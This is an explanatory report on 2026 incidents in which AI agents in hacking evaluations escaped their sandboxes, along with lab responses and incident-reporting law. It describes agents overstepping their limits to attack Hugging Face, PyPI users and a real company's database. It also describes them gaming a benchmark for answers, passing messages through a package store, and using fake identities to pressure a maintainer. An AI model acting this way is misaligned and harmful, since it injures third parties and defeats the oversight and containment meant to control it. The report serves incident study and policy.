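Before releasing a new model, labs test how well it can hack so they know which safeguards it needs. For these tests, they usually switch off the filters that would block an attack and rely instead on isolating the test system. In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, all disclosed that models in such tests had attacked real organisations or people.

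In these tests the model works as an agent, running commands on a computer, often for hours, without a person directing each step. A typical task is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text, the flag.

### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct connection to the internet. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package store that it hosted itself. Artifactory had internet access so that it could fetch packages, which meant the sandboxes' isolation depended on Artifactory's security.

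OpenAI had several warnings that it wasn't secure enough. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates:

- In late May 2026, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security alert led staff to a hacking test called ExploitGym. They found that its agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.
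- On July 4, heavy traffic from the agents crashed Artifactory. The next day, staff found signs that an intruder had administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, blocked the known flaws and resumed hacking tests on July 7.
- On July 8, agents got back onto the internet through another flaw, which nobody had known about.

The people who handled the crash seem not to have known what their colleagues had learned in May and June. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders responsible for that response didn't know about the message board or why it mattered. Staff fixed the flaws they had found, then let the same kinds of agents use Artifactory again.

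From July 11 to July 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to ExploitGym. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also accessed five customer datasets, according to Hugging Face's findings reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

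Hugging Face caught the intrusion first, with software that uses an AI model to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on July 16, before the company knew who was responsible. The company had found no tampering with public models or published packages, but it had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. Its investigators first tried commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked requests containing real attack code, so they switched to an open-weight model on their own machines.

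On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alert came two days later. On July 20, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another service, and OpenAI (2026) told the public the next day. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said his company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

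The design of the test contributed to the problem. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the flag by cheating, but they carried on because they had read online that the test also checked how an agent found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the break-in couldn't have raised their scores.

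OpenAI also didn't monitor the models' written reasoning in these tests, although it did so in many training runs and in most internal coding work. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods after studying this incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the June alert came two weeks before the break-in but didn't prevent it.

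### Anthropic's three incidents become four

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic started the search on July 23, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and identified the three incidents the next day. By July 30 it had been in touch with two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

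All six runs used test systems from Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular.

In September, Anthropic published a follow-up that corrected the July account. The first search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them. It dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, bringing the total to four incidents and seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking, and found no other incidents as serious.

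In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had accessed several hundred rows of data in a real company's database. The follow-up adds that the model also deleted records.

The best-known incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which put a malicious package on PyPI. The package was available for about an hour, according to the July account, and the model published three versions of it, according to the follow-up. Fifteen real systems installed the package before PyPI's security systems removed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

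### Irregular and the case at Meta

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026). It tests models for several labs. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. The OpenAI case was separate from the one at Hugging Face.

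Meta disclosed its case on August 5. It said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model then exploited a weakness in another organisation's service. The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* cites a report in The Information that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, altered the victim's internal systems. Nobody has publicly named the victim. Two days later, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) issued a letter questioning Meta's containment, its monitoring and its process for approving weaker safeguards during tests.

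Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* mainly discusses one test, which measured whether a model could help a disloyal employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers made up a name for the company, and their background check missed a little-known real website with the same name. Because the test machines had internet access, some models attacked the real site.

Irregular gives several reasons for not noticing. It typically runs thousands of simulations for a customer and delivers results within 48 to 72 hours. Fewer than one in 10,000 of the advanced simulations went wrong, usually after hundreds of steps. And because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks, ordinary monitoring tools flag nearly everything.

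Irregular treats its customers' later disclosures as part of the same issue, which began with a single test scenario. That explains the attacks on the company whose name matched an invented one, but not the PyPI package, since Anthropic says that each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario. The incidents did have an open internet connection in common. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. That is reasonable, but the lab has to know about the access, and Anthropic was telling its models that they had none. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup with its customers and to recheck invented names before every run.

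### The UK tests with the internet left on

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. They deliberately gave the agents internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations.

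In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. The institute found that no harm resulted, though it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

The unauthorised activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, security staff received an alert about data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and within an hour they had stopped every run. They responded much faster than OpenAI or Anthropic did. But the alert came from general security monitoring, because the institute did not monitor the tests as they ran.

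The institute had decided that open internet access was an acceptable risk with earlier models, and acknowledges that it was too slow to revisit that decision. By July 25, OpenAI's announcement had been public for four days. The institute says it already uses finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it could have limited this one. Willison was surprised that the agents had no network restrictions and found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets.

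### Operational failure or misalignment?

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model, and an alignment failure is behaviour the developers did not intend. Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out of their test environment, while Claude had used a connection that was already open.

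That difference isn't entirely to Anthropic's credit. An open connection is easy to find before a test, unlike an unknown flaw. OpenAI's security tools raised alarms that staff misjudged, but Anthropic and Irregular had no working alarm, and the fault went unnoticed from January to July. On the other hand, each of Anthropic's runs involved only one agent, whereas about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to a later complaint by California.

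The July evidence had already cast doubt on the claim about alignment. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it continued the attack. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it saw gave the year as 2026.

By September, Anthropic had changed its explanation of the incidents. It now attributes them to two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the recorded run after editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the history of the run, were much more likely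 to recognise a real system. Anthropic regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured that its newest model, an internal research version, stopped on its own once it recognised that its target was real. But when researchers reran that model from earlier points, it usually continued the attack.

The UK results also suggest that operational mistakes were not the only cause, because the same model misbehaved for a different tester who had opened the connection on purpose. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unauthorised actions, compared with one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These are small numbers from one exercise, and some of its instructions misled the agent into concluding that no permitted solution existed. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where the instructions were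 correct.

So the models' behaviour was partly to blame, but Anthropic says none of its incidents would have occurred if the test systems had been offline as intended, which is very likely right. A lab can disconnect a machine today, but nobody yet knows how to train a model that reliably stops in these situations.

### Checks that would have helped

The simplest check is to try opening an outside web page from each test machine before the test starts. This takes about a minute and would have exposed the fault behind all of Anthropic's incidents and very probably Meta's. Anthropic lists checking every route to the internet among the measures that could have prevented its incidents.

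Reading logs works less well if people read only a sample. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so a person who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing a bad one. An automatic alert for any connection to the public internet would have worked much better. It also avoids Irregular's problem with suspicious-looking logs, because any such connection from a machine that is supposed to be offline is a fault, whatever the agent does with it.

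A second AI model can also read an agent's reasoning and flag trouble. But when Anthropic tried its new monitors of this kind on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action, caught such behaviour reliably.

| Case | Check before the test | Check during the test |
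|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | A test for direct internet access would have found nothing; cutting off Artifactory's own access would probably have prevented the intrusion | Stopping all hacking tests after the June 27 alert could have prevented it |
| Anthropic and Irregular | Opening an outside web page would have revealed the fault | An alert for outside connections would have cut months to minutes |
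| Meta and Irregular | Probably the same as for Anthropic | Probably the same as for Anthropic |
| UK AI Security Institute | Allowing only downloads from approved sites would probably have blocked most of the actions | Live monitoring could have ended the activity up to three days sooner |

A simple test was least likely to catch the problem at OpenAI. The company says it had tested and validated the sandbox. Just after the rebuild in July, the first three attempts to reach outside addresses through Artifactory failed, so a quick check that day might have passed too. But by then staff had known for more than a month that agents could get online without permission. Keeping the hacking tests off until Artifactory could no longer reach the internet would have been safer, though it would have delayed the research somewhat.

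Clearer instructions are another easy measure. Neither Anthropic's prompts nor the institute's told the agents to stay away from outside systems. Anthropic thinks clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. When its researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Labs shouldn't rely on instructions alone, though, because they only work if the model obeys them.

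### Pauses and new rules

OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the attack, restricted access to its weights, and removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes. Agents that run risky code now need two separate layers of network isolation. OpenAI also requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, a rule that would have made stopping the default on June 27.

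The August pause in reinforcement learning gave staff time to strengthen and attack-test the research systems, but this didn't prevent another escape. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* discloses a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. This time the company stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. The second escape came less than four weeks after OpenAI published its plan to prevent one, though it had said in August that some research systems still needed upgrades.

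Anthropic has added monitoring, strengthened its test systems, and set requirements that outside testers must meet before they run unreleased models without filters. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR. Its pre-release tests now include a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of this exercise, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. That is an improvement, but the rate is still far too high to rely on a model's judgement instead of isolation.

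### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights a whole community shares. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports Bonta's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices.

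OpenAI's timeline supports part of that argument. Staff couldn't have predicted which flaw the agents would find in July, or that the agents would choose Hugging Face. But after the warnings in May and June, staff could have foreseen that more tests of the same kind could lead to another escape.

According to Xinhua, the complaint also says that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If those figures are right, OpenAI disclosed no more than a third of the incidents, though many of the others may have been minor and it may not have been legally required to report them.

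*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major lab has identified. The cases at Anthropic and Meta offer some support for that reply. OpenAI also pointed to the detailed reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, but an order setting conditions for future tests would probably matter more than the penalties.

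## Do companies disclose incidents without being made to?

OpenAI may not have broken any reporting rule by staying silent about most of the incidents counted in California's complaint, because the laws that bind frontier labs cover a narrow range of events. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, notes that several jurisdictions already had reporting rules that summer. The public still learned of the incidents only from independent researchers and announcements by labs, victims and government testers.

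### What California requires

SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires every frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

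The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", but only if death or bodily injury results.
- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- "Loss of control of a frontier model", again only if it kills or injures someone.
- A model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

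A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

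Because of the injury condition on the first kind of incident, a lab wouldn't have to tell the state that a thief had copied its best model's weights unless somebody got hurt or a catastrophe followed. Legislators added this condition late in the process. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written days before the final votes, lists among the changes made to satisfy opponents a rule that some kinds of incident would count only if they caused harm. The same round of changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

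The law's whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces, keeps part of the wider definition, under which a theft of weights also counts if it damages property. That definition affects which employees the law protects, but it doesn't widen the company's duty to report.

The exception for evaluations applies to the fourth kind of incident, deception by a model, which counts only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The wording seems narrower than that. OpenAI's test measured hacking and wasn't designed to make models deceive their developer, so the exception may not have applied.

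The intrusion more likely fell outside the law because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. A lawyer could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI, but would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state itself thought the hack didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought it was a strong law. By September he was saying that Governor Newsom should have accepted his broader 2024 bill.

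Even when the duty applies, the public learns very little. The report form covers the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the model was in internal use, but not what caused the incident or how the company fixed it. Members of the public can also file reports through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Nobody can obtain any of these reports through a public records request. Officials may pass them to the governor, legislators and other agencies, but CalMatters (2025) noted that even those copies may leave out whatever a company calls a trade secret.

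From 2027 the office must also send the governor and Legislature a yearly summary that combines the incidents and omits the companies' names, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The first summary could be nearly empty. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, found that no breakout so far had clearly met the law's definition. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to tell an organisation that their model has attacked it.

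### The other reporting rules

Several other laws could apply to an incident at a lab, though legislators wrote most of them with different problems in mind.

| Rule and who must report | Event that triggers it | Deadline and recipient | Who else finds out | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: frontier developers | One of four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in danger | Governor and Legislature, through a yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | In force |
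| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315: large developers | Essentially the same definition | 72 hours, to the state | No general duty to tell the public | Start at the beginning of 2027 |
| EU AI Act: developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incident" | "Without undue delay", to the AI Office | No automatic publication | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act: makers of software and devices sold in the EU | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, to national responders and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Affected users | Reporting duty since September 11, 2026 |
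| California breach law: businesses that hold personal data | Theft of certain unencrypted personal information | 30 days, to the residents affected | The attorney general, if more than 500 residents are affected | In force |
| US securities rule: listed companies | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgement, in a public filing | Everyone | In force since December 2023 |

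New York and Illinois give labs three days to report an incident, which is less time than California allows. But their laws share the main weakness of California's, which is that a lab doesn't have to report an event that doesn't meet the legal definition of a reportable incident.

Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not Meta, have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which sets deadlines for a first report: two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories then send updates until they have resolved the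 incident.

The Code clearly treats some cyberattacks as serious incidents, but the Act doesn't mention them. According to Fischer and Presta, the European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that cybersecurity breaches count.

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates products, so it covers programs that people install, such as Claude Code or the ChatGPT desktop application, much more clearly than it covers a model on a lab's own servers. Article 14 counts an incident as severe if it could lead to malicious code entering the product or running on a user's systems, so a company can't wait to see whether anyone is harmed before reporting it.

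Breach-notification laws protect people whose data a company has lost. California passed the first in the United States, and every other state followed. At the start of 2026, California added a 30-day limit for notification. These laws cover specific kinds of personal information, such as a name together with a Social Security number, so the theft of source code or model weights doesn't trigger them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines personal data more broadly and generally gives companies 72 hours to report a breach to a regulator.

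The securities rule produces the most public disclosure of the six, but it doesn't yet reach most of the labs in this debate. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, are listed, but OpenAI is not. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions that Anthropic filed papers for a planned share sale in October 2026. A lab covered by the rule still decides for itself whether an incident would matter to a reasonable investor.

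### Four incidents under each rule

Applying these rules to four of the year's incidents reveals large gaps. The table shows how the rules would have applied to each incident if the New York, Illinois and Cyber Resilience Act duties had already been in force.

| Rule | Claude Code leak | Axios malware in OpenAI's signing job | Hugging Face intrusion | Anthropic model's package on PyPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
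| California SB 53 | No | No | No, according to the state | Almost certainly not |
| New York and Illinois | No | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Probably not | Probably yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| California breach law | No, if Anthropic is right that no customer data leaked | No sign of it | Possibly, but the duty would be Hugging Face's | Possibly, but the duty would be the victim's |
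| US securities rule | No, Anthropic wasn't listed | No, OpenAI wasn't listed | No | No |

Anthropic published Claude Code's source code by mistake, but no law in the table requires a company to report the loss of its own secrets unless the loss also endangers users, investors or personal data. That seems reasonable for the code of a command-line tool. It's harder to defend for model weights, because companies often wouldn't have to report losing those either.

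The Axios case is the only one that a rule would fairly clearly have covered. Malware ran in a job that could access OpenAI's signing certificate, so the incident could have led to malicious code on users' machines. OpenAI told the public ten days later. The Cyber Resilience Act, a European law on product security, would have required a first warning within 24 hours of OpenAI becoming aware of such an incident. That makes it the best law for catching failures in a release pipeline, far better than any of the AI laws.

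OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the Hugging Face intrusion, though it may not have had to. Fischer and Presta think it's unclear whether reporting was required, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI did have to report it, but that companies may not have to report future incidents.

The EU AI Office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story. The office then sent both companies questions about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Fischer and Presta call this an investigation, but the Commission described it only as "requests for information".

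But OpenAI filed no formal report about another incident, which involved RubyGems, a package registry for the Ruby programming language. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before companies must report it. When a company reports one doubtful case and not another, outsiders can't tell whether it is reading the law differently each time or choosing which incidents to report.

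The PyPI package shows a flaw in breach laws, which require the organisation that lost the data to disclose the breach. That makes sense when the attacker is a criminal, but when the attacker is a lab's model, the lab may be the only party that knows. The two victims Anthropic had contacted by July 30 hadn't noticed the breaches, so they couldn't have warned their customers, and no American law clearly required Anthropic to tell the victims.

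### Attempts to close the gap

OpenAI published its request for changes to SB 53 on August 21, 2026. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. According to Constantin, OpenAI defined these incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

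This definition would cover the Hugging Face intrusion. It would also cover the PyPI package, because Anthropic's model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. It wouldn't cover an escape that stopped at the lab's own network, so OpenAI's warnings in May and June would have stayed private. It also wouldn't cover a theft of weights by human hackers.

On September 18, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which asked officials for advice on a broader change: extending the definition to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The order also brought forward the deadline for SB 813's auditor criteria to May 1, 2027. The resulting recommendations came out two months later. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting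 even stronger* (2026), they would expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown. Neither the recommendations nor the ASSURE Act, a December bill that would tighten the deadlines, is law, so the September 2025 definition still stands.

The federal government has moved faster but with less legal force. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for these disclosures. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents that happen while companies train and test AI agents.

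Those practices contain a better definition than SB 53's. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that made such an incident foreseeable or imminent. If an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, the event counts as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Under these definitions, OpenAI would probably have had something to report in late May, when staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

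Other countries have the same gap. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the rules on AI.

### What companies disclose voluntarily

Labs and software companies make four main kinds of voluntary disclosure. The best known is the public post-mortem, an account of what failed and why. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's report on its 2025 model bugs are unusually detailed examples that contain far more than the four items on California's form.

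Companies also notify victims, though their speed and care vary considerably. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, the company waited a month to tell the Australian government, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings before finishing its investigation.

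A third practice is coordinated disclosure, where whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. Bloom Security did this with npm's trusted publishing. In June 2025, OpenAI adopted a policy for flaws that its own models find in other people's software, with no fixed timetable by default. Coordinated disclosure works well for flaws in code, since the maker can issue a fix, but it doesn't cover cases where a model has already used the flaw against somebody.

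The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, and an incident monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rely heavily on news coverage. They are useful for studying harms that somebody has already reported, but they can't reveal incidents that a lab has kept to itself. MITRE, an American research organisation, runs a scheme in which companies share anonymised incidents with one another. This may make companies more candid, but the public can't see the reports.

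Smaller organisations disclose too. In October 2026, agents being evaluated by the testing company Trajectory Labs attacked the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, in search of benchmark answers that didn't exist. Both organisations published accounts on the same day, though no regulator required them to. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, notes that Trajectory described its own failures at length, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Neely thinks the pressure to publish came from each side's certainty that the other would.

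### Evidence that labs speak up

The events of July 2026 are the best evidence for relying on voluntary disclosure. Within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) observes that the incidents at other companies had been neither discovered nor disclosed before then.

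Anthropic's disclosure is more impressive than OpenAI's. When OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and Hugging Face's investigators might have traced the agents themselves. The victims in Anthropic's case had noticed nothing, so if Anthropic had kept quiet, probably no one would have found out. In October, Anthropic also told the government that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to use failed to load.

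Voluntary disclosure also spread information between companies faster than SB 53 would have. With only a confidential report to California and an anonymised summary the next year, Anthropic wouldn't have known in July to check its test machines for internet access.

Even this good example depended on events that might easily not have happened. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had disclosed its incident, which OpenAI had discovered partly because Hugging Face published an account of the intrusion. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, Anthropic's faulty test setup might have stayed online for months longer.

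### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The company told its staff at a meeting that April and informed its board. The public found out in July 2024 from a New York Times article by Cade Metz, *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*.

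According to the Times, OpenAI's executives decided not to announce the breach publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also didn't tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The hacker hadn't reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

Those reasons would still be enough under most of the rules in force today. Nobody was hurt, so SB 53 wouldn't apply. The hacker took no customer records, so breach laws probably wouldn't either. Rules for listed companies wouldn't apply because OpenAI still isn't one. An American lab that suffered the same intrusion in December 2026 could legally make the same decision. But other labs would have had good reason to want to know that someone was stealing a competitor's technical secrets, and the FBI is better placed than the executives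 to judge who the hacker was.

Later cases suggest that some companies still delay disclosure or stay silent. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test by an outside firm, and did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta. The figures in California's complaint against OpenAI suggest the same pattern, although nobody has published the list of incidents they are based on.

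Some incidents are reported late because the company is slow to detect them. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before the company knew. A legal deadline like SB 53's, which gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident, wouldn't have shortened that part. The law's reporting section also sets no standard for how hard developers must look for incidents, so a lab with poor monitoring has less to report than a careful one. GovAI's proposals would partly address this by specifying which data developers must preserve and requiring more reliable ways to trace an agent back to its operator.

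The record so far suggests that labs usually disclose an incident when a victim or reporter is likely to reveal it anyway, and sometimes when nobody else could. It doesn't justify relying on labs to disclose every incident.

### What disclosure laws have achieved elsewhere

The longest experience with mandatory disclosure comes from breach-notification laws, and the best-known study of them found a modest benefit. Because American states adopted these laws in different years, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, could compare states that had passed a law with states that hadn't yet. They measured how the rate of identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission changed in each group from 2002 to 2009. This design controls for nationwide trends and for lasting differences between states, such as California's generally higher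 rate of fraud.

The paper estimates that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. It also cites an estimate that breaches caused up to 35% of known identity thefts, which would mean the laws prevented at most about 2% of all identity theft.

The result is somewhat fragile, since an earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. Many victims never complain to the commission, and a new law might encourage more of them to do so, which would hide some of its benefit. Companies also operate across state lines, so one state's law can affect people in other states. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint first notified about 35,000 Californians of a breach, as California's law required, then wrote to more than 100,000 people elsewhere after a public outcry. Such spillovers shrink the measured difference between states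 with and without a law, so the true effect may be larger than 6.1%.

Disclosure laws might work by letting victims protect themselves or by making companies more careful. The evidence for the first is better. In a national survey for the RAND Corporation, Ablon and colleagues (2016) found that 62% of people who received a breach notice accepted free credit monitoring, while only 11% stopped dealing with the company. If customers rarely leave after a breach of their own data, they seem unlikely to leave a lab because its model hacked someone else.

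For labs, the larger benefit would probably come from learning from each other's incidents, as in aviation. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes and near misses to a confidential system run by NASA. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. The system doesn't punish anyone or inform customers, but it helps the rest of the industry learn from what nearly went wrong. California's reports are also confidential, but a yearly summary of combined figures is unlikely to show another lab's engineers what to fix.

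Protection from penalties matters because a candid report can be used against the company that wrote it. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would value the same details as a safety engineer: what failed, when the company found out, and what its staff knew at the time. GovAI suggests trying out a safe harbour, a promise that early and honest reporting will reduce a company's legal exposure. Some companies might then escape penalties they deserve. A sensible limit would be to protect the report but leave the company liable for harm that other evidence can prove.

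### Would wider duties produce too many reports?

A common objection to wider reporting duties is that companies will report everything to be safe, and officials will miss the few reports that matter. Companies do sometimes over-report. After the EU's data protection rules took effect in 2018, Britain's data regulator received about 500 calls a week on its breach line. Roughly a third came from organisations that decided, after talking to the regulator's staff, that they didn't need to report anything. In 2024 an official at the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked listed companies to stop using the form for material incidents before they had decided whether an incident was material.

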